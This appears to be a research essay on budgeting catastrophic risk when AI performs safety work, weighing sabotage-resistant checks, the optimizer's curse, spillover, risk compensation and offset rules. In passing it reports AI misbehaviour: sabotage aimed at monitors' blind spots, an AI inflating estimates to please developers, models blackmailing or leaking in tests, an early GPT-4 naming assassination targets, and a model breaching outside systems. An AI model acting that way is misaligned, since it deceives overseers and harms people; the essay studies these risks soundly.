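Models do far better when someone else has chosen the problem and there is a score to improve. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended research problems typical of AI development. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The best human expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to get the same result, with a wide margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's work cost about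 a thirtieth as much.

The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of having a score. But together with the experiments by Wen, Chen and their colleagues, they suggest that AI is already good at improving a score and still poor at deciding whether the score is worth improving. A developer can probably trust AI more to improve a score than to choose one.

### How good a check has to be

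The TASTE percentages don't directly measure the accuracy of a check, because picking the better of two proposals is different from finding a flaw in finished work, but they are convenient for illustration. Suppose S has a 30 percent chance of producing a flawed output, and a check is equally accurate on sound and flawed outputs.

| What the developer does | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Skips S | 5.92% |
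| Runs S and always uses the output | 6.09% |
| Runs S and follows a check that is right 60% of the time | 6.23% |
| Runs S and follows a check that is right 77% of the time | 5.81% |
| Runs S and follows a perfect check | 5.23% |

The 60 percent check is worse than no check. Out of 100 outputs it would reject 46, but only 18 of those would be flawed. Discarding an output doesn't undo the hazard of running S, so using the output is better unless the chance of a flaw is above about 45 percent. Among the rejected outputs that chance is only 39 percent, so the developer would discard too much good work.

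In this example, a check has to be right about 72 percent of the time before running S is better than skipping it. Several weak checks can together reach that level if their mistakes are independent. An average accuracy like 77 percent is a poor guide to how well a check works against sabotage, because the saboteur can choose the flaws that the check is worst at finding.

### The optimizer's curse

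Even if every output is sound and every estimate is honest, a developer who picks the safety tasks with the largest estimated benefits will usually get less benefit than estimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The highest estimate in a set is likely to be an overestimate. In one of the paper's examples, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

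Suppose a developer is choosing among ten safety tasks. Each has a hazard of 1 percent and would in fact remove 20 percent of the hazards of A and B. The developer's estimates of that reduction are right on average but have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the highest of the ten will average about 35 percent. If the developer picks the task with the highest estimate, it will enter about −1.09 percentage points in the budget, when the true net entry is −0.22. If it then adds another task whose hazard equals the whole apparent net reduction, the total risk goes up.

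Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. If safety tasks of this kind remove 20 percent on average, and their true effects vary about as much as the errors in the estimates, the developer should move each estimate halfway towards 20, so an estimate of 35 percent becomes 27.5. In the example with ten identical tasks, the true effects don't vary at all, so the estimate should become 20.

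A fresh test of the chosen task also removes the bias, as long as the developer doesn't use the new results to choose again. This is a reason to distrust the score of the best of 150 automatically generated methods and give more weight to that method's result on a hidden benchmark.

The curse is strongest where estimates are least reliable. If two safety tasks are equally useful, the one with the noisier estimate is more likely to come top of a long list. Ranking tasks by estimated risk reduction therefore tends to favour conceptual and speculative work over a routine security repair whose effect engineers can measure. The standard correction assumes that the errors are random. If the AI that proposes the tasks also estimates their risk reduction, and has learned that large numbers please its developer, the developer would have to correct for that bias too, and could not tell its size from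 the spread of the estimates.

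## When sound safety work still raises risk

Safety work can raise total risk even when the monitoring tool works, the evaluation is accurate, and the developer has estimated the benefit honestly. This is because people respond to a safer AI system. They sell it, build on it, trust it with more, and sometimes use it to hurt others. A task's net entry should include these responses, even though many happen months later and outside the developer's control.

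### Safety methods that also speed up AI

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general ability that is a side effect of safety work. Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by better judging how sure it should be, or by lying less. Knowing more facts is a gain in capability, so they prefer that safety researchers work on the other two.

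The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it also made chatbots much more pleasant to use. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended the research shortly after ChatGPT came out. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that simpler training methods worked nearly as well and that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

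A commenter objected that ChatGPT owed most of its success to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of new investment. According to another comment, $10 billion is 2 to 5 percent of all AI investment, and an increase of that size would, at a guess, bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) forward by a week or two.

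Shortening AI development by even a week may matter in a catastrophe budget. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an extra month of development lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083 when companies are racing. Losing a week therefore adds about 0.019 to the hazard, which raises a 75 percent risk to about 75.5 percent, an increase of about 4,700 microdooms. A safety method that shortens development by a week has to remove about 1.4 percent of the total hazard to offset this, and one that shortens it by a month has to remove nearly 6 percent.

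Like Gan's other results, these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's guesses. They apply to the period when AI takes over AI research. A week lost years earlier probably matters less, because researchers then have only weak systems to study. Christiano similarly says that most effective safety work will come when systems are much closer to being dangerous.

Speed matters more than safety effort in Gan's model. If every company raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power but kept racing, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. If they all kept to the slower pace that is best for them as a group, the risk would fall to 4.1 percent.

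Christiano claims that others would have done the work anyway. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that such work does much more harm than it appears to, and that a merely plausible argument for advancing capabilities isn't good enough. A developer who uses Christiano's claim to discount the capabilities spillover also has to discount the safety credit. If a rival would have published the same method a month later, the developer's work speeds up capabilities by at most a month, but it also brings the safety benefit forward by only a month.

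Much of the spillover may come from making models more useful rather than from new technical ideas. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that a better-behaved model earns more money for training the next one and helps more with AI research. They doubt that incidental insights matter as much, since so many people already work on capabilities full time. But they mention one team whose work on letting models read longer texts "would not have been possible" without ideas from interpretability, the study of models' internal workings.

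*From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that misalignment may hold back capabilities, because nobody can effectively automate research with a system they can't control. If so, solving alignment would speed up capabilities progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that safety progress may be harder to speed up than capabilities progress because it is harder to measure.

### What benchmarks say about spillover

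If safety and capability always rose together, spillover would be unavoidable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this by combining ability tests into a single capability score for each model and comparing it with the model's safety scores. On a scale where 100 percent means two tests rank the models identically, capability correlated at 79 percent with MT-Bench, a conversation test, and at 62 percent with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Researchers had used both to measure alignment, but they were hardly distinct from ordinary ability tests, which correlated with one another at about 68 percent.

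Later results are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously, found a correlation of only about 10 percent between general ability and safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several safety tests on up to 22 models. In one test, models read records of what AI agents did and judged which were unsafe. Overall accuracy correlated at 71 percent with general knowledge, but the ability to recognise harmless records correlated at only 16 percent, down from 85 percent when they had tested just nine models. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak documents, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse.

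So a developer can't assume that more capable models will be safer, but there seems to be room for safety work that doesn't increase capability. But comparing different models can't show what a method does to one model. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring each method's effect on both safety and general ability. Chen and colleagues did part of this in their automated experiments when they discarded training methods that damaged a model's abilities. For a catastrophe budget, the developer also needs to know whether a method improved those abilities.

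### Spending the safety gain on more risk

People who feel safer often take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post, gives RLHF as a possible example from AI. RLHF makes models more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous ones. In the comments, the writer says the post was meant to set out the logic, not to argue that it applies in any particular field.

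Safety work that makes each task less hazardous can still raise total risk if it leads the developer to run tasks it would otherwise refuse. Suppose, as before, that safety task S cuts all later hazards by 40 percent. The developer refuses any task with a hazard above 8 percent, so it has refused task C, which has a hazard of 10 percent. After S, the hazard of C really is 6 percent, so the developer runs it and takes on a risk it had been avoiding.

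| Plan | Total risk |
|---|---|
| A, B | 5.92% |
| S, A, B | 4.54% |
| S, A, B, C | 10.26% |
| A, B, C | 15.33% |

Everything the developer believes about C is true, unlike in the earlier case of a mistaken evaluation. The net entry of S is +4.34 percentage points if the developer runs C only because of S, and −5.06 if it would have run C anyway. Even perfect measurements of the hazards would not show which entry is right, because that depends on what managers would have decided without S.

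The extra risk may be worth taking for what C produces. But the developer can gain from a risk that is bad for everyone else. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". A developer won't release a very unsafe system, because the release would ruin the developer, and a very safe system does little harm. A system between these extremes is safe enough for the developer to profit from but too dangerous for society.

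Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion from releasing a system and lose $100 billion in a disaster, while society as a whole would gain $20 billion and lose $2 trillion. The developer will release the system once the chance of disaster is below 10 percent, but the release is worthwhile for society only below 1 percent. Safety work that lowers the chance from 12 to 8 percent would then lead the developer to release a system it would otherwise have kept back, at an expected loss to society. If the work lowered the chance to half a percent, the release would be worthwhile for society too.

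Competition can widen the valley. In Gan's model, each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates and accepts a delay only if the delay removes enough hazard. A discovery that makes every stage safer leaves less hazard for a delay to remove, so each company has less reason to wait. Whether the extra speed cancels the whole safety gain depends on how steeply the hazard rises with speed.

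In other race models, too, whether risk rises or falls depends on the conditions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI forward, but it can raise or lower the chance of doom, depending on the size of the market. A safety tool that saves staff time and computing power is in effect an extra resource, so it could also raise or lower that chance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably improve safety when those developers are only slightly more careful than their rivals. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two rival states and find that whether the one that is behind uses a risky technology depends partly on how hostile the two are.

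In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more immediately and moved them ahead faster, but it made a setback more likely if they won or tied. Falling behind drove participants to choose it. If real developers also respond more to their position than to the level of risk, safety work should cause less risk compensation than the theory suggests, and it would matter more whether the work helps a rival catch up.

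A developer can limit its own risk compensation by fixing its total risk limit before it knows what the safety work will achieve. In the example, a limit of 6 percent would rule out C even after S. Fixing a limit doesn't restrain rivals who use the same safety method.

### The doomed rock climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, take the idea much further and argue that safety work may be harmful in general. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. At four feet she asks for chalk, which would help her to climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk turns a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

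1. A safety failure will certainly occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety work raises the expected power of AI at the time of that first failure.
4. If doing something is expected to make things go worse, nobody should do it.

The argument is valid, and Cappelen and colleagues present it as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They point out that the argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

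The first premise is the easiest to doubt. If each generation of AI carries the same 4 percent hazard, a failure is bound to happen eventually. But if the hazard starts at 4 percent and falls by a fifth with each generation, the total risk never exceeds about 18 percent. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can get. They also think safety requires precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. They may be right that the hazard can't fall to zero, but a budget covers a finite plan, and fifty generations at 0.1 percent each carry a total risk of only about 5 percent.

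The second premise, that failures keep getting worse as systems become more powerful, doesn't fit a catastrophe budget. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that if there is a maximum amount of damage, the argument works only up to the point at which a failure might cause it. A budget counts only catastrophes, so the total is the same whether a catastrophe comes from a powerful system or an even more powerful one.

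Something like the third premise can survive, however, if a small failure serves as a warning. Suppose an early system has a 50 percent chance of a survivable failure. If it fails, developers learn from it and the later, more powerful system carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If it doesn't fail, the later risk is 40 percent. The total risk is 25 percent. Now suppose that safety work halves the chance of the early failure and does nothing for the later system. The total risk rises to 32.5 percent, because developers are less likely to get a warning. The same work would have to cut the later risk by about 23 percent just to break even. (The figures are again illustrative.)

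Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, may be a real example. According to Guest and colleagues, Microsoft could apparently have used existing methods to make it less obviously misaligned. They think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, since the chatbot's behaviour made more people aware of the problem without doing much harm. The attack on Hugging Face also worked as a warning, since it led Anthropic to review its own tests.

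This version of the argument depends on people learning a lot from small failures, which Cappelen and colleagues doubt. They consider the objection to their view that a worse first failure might teach more, and reply that human institutions adapt too slowly to keep up. If so, preventing an early failure gives up less learning. The argument also counts only against work that hides symptoms in weak systems and fails in strong ones. It suggests that developers should record and publish the failures they prevent, so that a repair doesn't also remove the warning.

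### Problems that leaders can see and problems they can't

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, gives a more practical reason why good safety work might backfire. Some safety problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can understand them. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a legible problem remains unsolved, but they may release one with unsolved illegible problems, which are obscure to them. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has little or even negative value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

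Wei Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* gives examples of neglected problems, including the concentration of power after AGI, people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the possibility that AI needs to be good at philosophy before anyone can rely on it for safety research. A budget made up mainly of measurable hazards would probably leave out all three.

The argument depends on whether leaders wait. One commenter doubts that they do, and points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". But Anthropic says it delayed training its next model for safety reasons.

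Suppose a visible problem carries a 5 percent risk if nobody solves it, and a hidden problem carries a 10 percent risk that falls by one percentage point for every month before release. Suppose also that safety work by AI would solve the visible problem in two months instead of six.

If leaders would wait for the solution, the safety work brings the release forward by four months and raises the risk from 4 to 8 percent. If they would release after two months anyway, the work lowers the risk from 12.6 to 8 percent. The work is worth doing if the chance that leaders would wait is below about 53 percent. A cautious developer is more likely to wait, and so has more reason to worry about this effect than a reckless one.

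Wei Dai also discusses a reply from Christiano's defence of RLHF, that people may have to solve the visible problems first to gain the knowledge and skills for the hidden ones. Wei Dai responds by asking whether even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. That seems too quick, since researchers may be unable to make progress on a problem they can't test. Another commenter worries that the argument could draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems towards fruitless ones. A developer could avoid choosing between visible and hidden problems by solving the visible one and keeping the original release date, which would leave just as much time for the hidden one.

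### Security findings that help attackers

Attackers can use a report of a software flaw as well as the defenders who need to repair it. If the flaw is in the developer's own systems, engineers can usually repair it before any outsider hears of it. Containing the flaw is harder when it is in software that thousands of organisations use. Publishing the repair also reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the new version with the old one and then attack everyone who hasn't updated.

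The alternative is to leave the flaw in place and hope no attacker finds it. Suppose 1,000 machines have the flaw. An attacker who found it without help could exploit all of them for ten weeks before anyone noticed, for a total of 10,000 machine-weeks of exposure. If the developer publishes a repair, attackers need time to build an attack, and can then exploit only the machines that haven't yet updated. Publishing the repair reduces expected exposure if the chance of an attacker finding the flaw without help is above the threshold in the table. All inputs are illustrative.

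| How fast machines update | Attackers need a week | Attackers need a day |
|---|---|---|
| Half of those remaining every four weeks | 49% | 56% |
| Half of those remaining every three days | 1.2% | 4.9% |

In this example, the speed of updating matters far more than the speed of the attackers. A flaw is nearly always worth reporting if it is in a browser that updates itself, but may not be if it is in hospital equipment that technicians update once a year, unless the developer can get the repair installed before news of the flaw spreads.

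AI makes publishing a flaw more dangerous because attackers need less time to exploit it. But it also makes them more likely to find the flaw on their own, so keeping quiet is riskier too. After the attacks on Chrome and Hugging Face, it is hard to believe that a serious flaw will stay secret for long, which strengthens the case for finding and repairing it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises a second worry, that automated research could produce offensive abilities before the defences against them. Wei Dai lists a likely advantage for attackers among the neglected problems, because it would reduce the value of building defences faster. If attackers have that advantage, an AI trained to find flaws could add more risk than its repairs remove, even if every repair is worthwhile. The developer should therefore budget separately for the training that gives a model this skill and for each later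 use of it.

Research on models themselves can help both sides too. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some sensitive findings only with people working on safeguards. They admit that this makes it harder for other scientists to check and build on the results, so it could reduce the benefit the developer wants to enter in the budget.

### Obedient models and people with bad aims

A model that reliably does what its operators want will also do so for operators with terrible aims. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a tradeoff between two catastrophic risks, misaligned AGI taking control from humanity and aligned AGI letting a small group of people do so. Someone who wants to use AI to set up a dictatorship needs a system that carries out long plans as instructed, which a badly misaligned one would not do.

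Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment doesn't have to increase misuse, because AI could in principle be aligned with everyone's interests instead of one group's. In practice, they argue, the same techniques can be used to give a model good or bad goals. The same intervention in a model's internal workings can make it more honest or less honest, and further training can replace good goals with bad ones.

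Much depends on who has access to the model. Anyone who can talk to it can try to trick it into ignoring its rules. Retraining it takes more access, and changing its internal workings takes nearly complete access. Only the developer has that much, unless it publishes the model or someone steals it. Guest and colleagues cite research in which anyone with a full copy of a model could remove most of its safety training for only hundreds of dollars.

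Guest and colleagues also argue that the tradeoff is less severe for ordinary users. A model aligned with a well-meaning developer will refuse users' harmful requests, so better alignment reduces that kind of misuse. Alignment raises the risk when the model obeys someone with bad aims, or when training makes it helpful before making it harmless. An early version of GPT-4 had been through only the helpful stage. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names. OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it.

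Some safety aims conflict. Safety researchers often want an AI to accept correction, so that people can fix it if its goals turn out to be wrong. But an AI that accepts any correction also accepts one from a dictator or a thief. If it instead used its own judgement to resist misuse, it would be better protected against such people, but much more dangerous if its judgement were bad.

A budget captures these effects only if it counts the catastrophes that the safety work makes more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a future system carries a 6 percent risk of an AI takeover and a 1 percent risk of catastrophic misuse, and that alignment work halves the first and triples the second. A budget that counts only takeovers would show a reduction of 3 percentage points. The total risk falls from 6.94 to 5.91 percent, so the correct entry is a reduction of about 1 point. If the work made misuse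 four times as likely, the benefit would almost disappear.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion necessarily speculative and discuss only a few techniques. They are more hopeful about work that makes a model's behaviour stable under attack, since it doesn't directly give anyone new control. They also favour outside risk assessments and measures that slow races, which should reduce both kinds of catastrophe. The closest equivalent for a developer is to make the model more obedient only after protecting it from theft and limiting who can change its goals.

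### Where the sign is most secure

Repairs to the developer's own systems are the safety work most certain to reduce risk, because they make theft harder and don't help anyone else very much. Training models to follow instructions better is the least certain to reduce risk, because more of its effect depends on what other people do with the result, though it may still be the most valuable safety work there is.

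Risk evaluation falls between the two, because it helps only a developer who can still hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing also gives researchers less time to use each generation of AI for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long with each system before a more capable one replaces it.

The ratings in the table are judgements based on these arguments, since nobody has measured the effects for each kind of task.

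| Safety task | Speeds up AI | Encourages bolder use | Helps attackers | Makes misuse easier | How secure the negative sign is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the developer's own systems | Little | Some, if staff give AI more access | Little, if the repair stays private | No, it makes theft harder | Most secure |
| Monitoring and control | Some, because it makes risky systems usable | A lot | Some, if attackers learn what the monitor misses | Little, and it may catch misuse | Fairly secure if the developer keeps its other precautions |
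| Risk evaluation | Little, unless developers train on the tests | Some, after a good result | Some, if it publishes dangerous methods | Little | Fairly secure if a bad result can stop a release |
| Finding flaws in public software | Little | Little | A lot, until users update | Some, if others can use the same AI | Depends mainly on how fast users update |
| Training models to follow instructions | A lot | A lot | Some, because others can reuse the methods | A lot, if the wrong people control the model | Least secure |

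## Whether a risk limit should accept offsets

A developer can use a negative net entry to compare plans. In the microdoom example, the safety task has a hazard of 30 but lowers the total from 200 to 180, so the plan that includes it is safer.

The developer can also use the entry to meet a limit. If the limit is 200 microdooms, the claimed reduction lets the developer take on another task that carries 20, but the total stays within the limit only if the reduction was real.

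A mistake about the safety task's value leads to more risk when a developer uses the offset to justify extra risk than when they only compare plans. If the task's output turns out to be useless, the developer has taken on 250 microdooms rather than 230.

### Arguments for and against

The main argument for accepting offsets is that a limit on gross risk discourages work that would lower the total. Together, the safety task and the ten ordinary tasks have a gross risk of 230, which is over the limit. The developer could drop two ordinary tasks and run the other eight with the safety task, for a gross risk of 190 and a true total of 150. But the ordinary tasks earn the money, so the developer will probably drop the safety task instead and run all ten ordinary tasks, for a total of 200.

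The usual objection to offsets, that the developer is certain to run the hazard while the reduction is only a forecast, holds only if such forecasts tend to be too high. A probability of catastrophe already averages over what the developer doesn't know, so an even chance of removing 100 microdooms or none is worth as much as removing 50 for certain. But the forecasts probably do tend to be too high, because the safety work may be flawed, go unused or encourage riskier behaviour, and few surprises would make the reduction larger than forecast.

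The developer also estimates its own credit, and a higher estimate lets it do more profitable work. A gross limit doesn't fully solve this, because the developer still estimates the hazards and has an incentive to keep those estimates low. But incidents give outsiders some evidence about hazards, whereas measuring a reduction requires knowing what would have happened without the safety task, which nobody can observe.

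Finally, the people exposed to the risk haven't agreed to the trade. I don't think this counts for much against the safety task alone, because the people who bear its hazard are also safer on balance. It counts for more against the offset, because the developer makes money from the extra task while everyone else is, at best, only as safe as they were before either task. A limit could therefore let a safety task's credit cancel that task's own hazard, but not the hazard of other tasks.

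### How the US nuclear regulator treats bundled changes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to decide whether one safety improvement can offset another risk. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), covers operators who want to change a power plant's design or operation. An operator may submit several changes as a bundle, even if some of them raise the risk.

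The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage a reactor's core.

| Change in core damage frequency per reactor-year | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Clear decrease | Meets the guideline, whatever the plant's total |
| Increase of less than 1 in a million | Considers it without a calculated total, but wants the focus on lowering risk if the total may be well above 1 in 10,000 |
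| Increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Increase of more than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The NRC accepts offsets. Suppose one change adds 8 in a million to a plant's risk and another removes 9 in a million (illustrative numbers). The first change alone would need evidence that the plant's total risk is low, but the two together are a net decrease and meet the numerical guideline.

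It sets many conditions, though. The operator has to quantify each change separately, and the changes should normally be related, for example by affecting the same system. The bundle shouldn't worsen any of the plant's leading accident risks or create a significant new one. The plant must also keep its safety margins and layers of defence, whatever the bundle's total effect on risk. If the operator later alters part of an approved bundle, it has to check whether the rest is still acceptable.

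One condition especially relevant to AI is that an operator should not accept more risk from fairly likely events, such as a burst steam generator tube, in exchange for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from giving agents live network access today in exchange for research that might prevent a takeover by some future model. It could still allow the developer to repair a test environment and then run more tests in it.

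Under the guide, the risk analysis should also match the plant as built and operated. An operator can get credit for installing a better valve, but research that might lead to a better valve would be hard to include. Much alignment work is research of that kind.

NRC staff acknowledge that a more generous policy was possible, but they chose a strict one because of uncertainties and because new safety issues keep emerging, even in a mature industry. AI developers have less operating experience and far higher risks. The AI Futures Project's example cap of 1 percent a month is about 11 percent a year for each company. That is over 1,000 times the NRC's figure of 1 in 10,000, and for a much worse outcome. At that level, the NRC's approach suggests keeping any reduction in risk instead of using it to allow more risk.

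### What happened with carbon credits

Carbon markets show what can happen when offsets are easier to get. A carbon credit is supposed to represent one ton of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that a project has removed or kept out of the air. Companies and governments buy credits to offset their emissions.

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which cover about a fifth of all credits issued. It estimates that less than 16 percent of the credits represented real reductions, although its totals, 812 million credits without real reductions out of 972 million, give 16.5 percent. The share of credits that represented real reductions was 68 percent for projects that destroy HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, 25 percent for avoided deforestation and 11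 percent for efficient cookstoves. Chinese wind farms and US forest management projects had no statistically significant effect on emissions.

Probst and colleagues count those last two groups as zero, which may be a little harsh, but they don't account for reductions that later reversed or that two projects both claimed. *Carbon credit markets*, from 10 New Insights in Climate Science, adds that projects removing carbon through tree planting and soil management also overstate their results.

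Third-party auditors had checked each project before it received credits. But the rules let developers choose favourable data and assumptions, so a project could pass its audit and still overstate its results.

There is no reason to expect the same percentages in AI, but the incentives are similar. Suppose a safety task adds 30 microdooms and delivers only 16 percent of the 50-microdoom reduction its developer claims. It removes 8, so the total rises from 200 to 222. At 68 percent, the rate for the best type of carbon project, it removes 34 and the total falls to 196. But if the developer had already used the claimed net saving of 20 to take on other risk, the total would be 216. At least 60 percent of the claimed reduction must be real for the task alone not to raise the total, and all of it must be real if the developer also uses the saving as an offset.

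### Four tests for a delegated alignment project

Probst and colleagues list four basic requirements for a carbon credit: the reduction would not have happened otherwise, it lasts, nobody counts it twice, and the estimate of its size is cautious. For AI, meeting the fourth requirement depends on whether anyone can check the estimate.

Suppose a developer asks an AI to train a model that is less likely to deceive its users. The project has a hazard of 30 microdooms. The developer plans to use the new model for ten tasks, one a month, and claims that each will be 5 microdooms safer.

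**Would the reduction have happened anyway?** If the company's own researchers would have found the same training method three months later, the AI's work protects only the first three tasks. The credit falls from 50 to 15, and the net entry becomes +15. In the US forest projects, many owners had been cutting fewer trees than average for decades before they joined, so they earned credits against the average without changing anything.

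A developer can also inflate the credit by making its plans more dangerous, since the same safety task earns more credit in a riskier plan. Similarly, some Russian chemical plants abruptly produced more waste gas once they could earn credits by destroying it. A developer should therefore commit to its list of later tasks before anyone estimates the credit.

The improvement may not last, because further training may undo it or the developer may replace the model. If either happens after five months, the credit is 25 and the net entry is +5. Forest projects set aside some credits in case of fires and other reversals, but one study of 57 projects found that they had still received 26.5 percent more credits than good risk management would allow. An AI credit should probably expire whenever the developer retrains or replaces the model, unless new tests show the benefit has survived.

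An offset can count the same benefit twice. Once the new model is in use, the developer will estimate each task at 15 microdooms instead of 20. The total, 30 + 150 = 180, already includes the benefit, so it would be wrong to subtract another 50 for the safety task and get 130. Two companies could also both claim credit for the same published method. Carbon offsets have a similar problem. More than half of cookstove projects are in areas where other projects claim credit for protecting the forest, so both may be claiming credit for the same trees.

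Reductions in catastrophe risk are harder to verify than the savings from cookstove projects. The most reliable of those projects metered stove or fuel use, while others relied on surveys. In one trial, 40 percent of households given a new stove kept using the old one as well, and firewood use didn't clearly fall. The chance of a catastrophe can't be metered, and although a developer can test how often the new model deceives people in new situations, converting the result into microdooms takes judgement. *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, which compares risk budgets across industries, calls verification the weakest link for AI.

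Fixing a known security hole would do much better on all four tests, especially if engineers can show that the old attack no longer works. Alignment research may be worth more, but giving it credit as an offset is much harder to defend.

### What AI developers do now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.4 (2026) instead has the company publish regular reports on whether its models' benefits justify the risks.

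If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own models add relatively little, it has to describe the benefits of continuing, which include its ability to contribute to safety research. Anthropic's policy doesn't require an estimate of how much risk that research removes, so the research serves as a reason for accepting risk but doesn't provide a number that anyone could add up or check.

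Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. If the argument about adding little risk plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. An outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information.

Anthropic says it changed its approach because if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. That concern is fair, but the accounting is one-sided. If Anthropic discounts its risks because other companies would create similar ones anyway, it should apply the same discount to its safety research, some of which other companies would also do.

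OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is closer to a limit on each model. OpenAI won't deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced their risks, and "Critical" capabilities also require safeguards during development. An internal group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group is giving credit for safeguards already in place, which is easier to justify than giving credit for research that might produce new ones.

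Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. This changes the baseline by treating the danger as already present, but it isn't an offset because it doesn't make anything safer.

These rules may soon change. After one of its models got into outside systems during tests, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

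### The Institute for Progress proposal

The Institute for Progress proposed a different approach in August 2026. Experts would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research into making AI models safer, making society more resilient, or spreading the use of existing AI.

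An offset allows more risky work in exchange for safety work, whereas IFP's plan would move resources from risky work to safety work. IFP hopes the automated research could eventually continue, but only after the safety problems are solved.

The proposal is vague on the hardest points. IFP wants a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to draw up the thresholds, and isn't asking anyone to apply them yet. Moving resources to safety work could also carry risks of its own. A company that used the freed computing power to run thousands of automated alignment researchers could be doing one of the riskier kinds of automated research.

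### Four ways to credit a safety task

A regulator could give safety work no credit, discount the credit, withhold it until someone has verified the benefit, or accept net accounting but also cap gross risk. The table applies each rule to the microdoom example, with a limit of 200 microdooms. The safety task itself carries 30. If it works, each ordinary task carries 15 instead of 20, and if its output is harmful, each carries 22. The cap on gross risk is 240. All the numbers are illustrative.

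| Rule | Ordinary tasks allowed | Total if the safety task works | Total if its output is useless | Total if its output is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, developer skips the safety task | 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| No credit, developer runs it anyway | 8 | 150 | 190 | 206 |
| Half credit | 9 | 165 | 210 | 228 |
| Credit after a perfect check | 11 if it passes, 8 if it fails | 195 | 190 | 190 |
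| Net limit of 200, gross cap of 240 | 10 | 180 | 230 | 250 |
| Full credit in advance, for comparison | 11 | 195 | 250 | 272 |

Giving no credit for safety work is the simplest rule and the hardest to abuse. But it makes a developer give up two ordinary tasks to run the safety task, and most developers would probably prefer not to do that.

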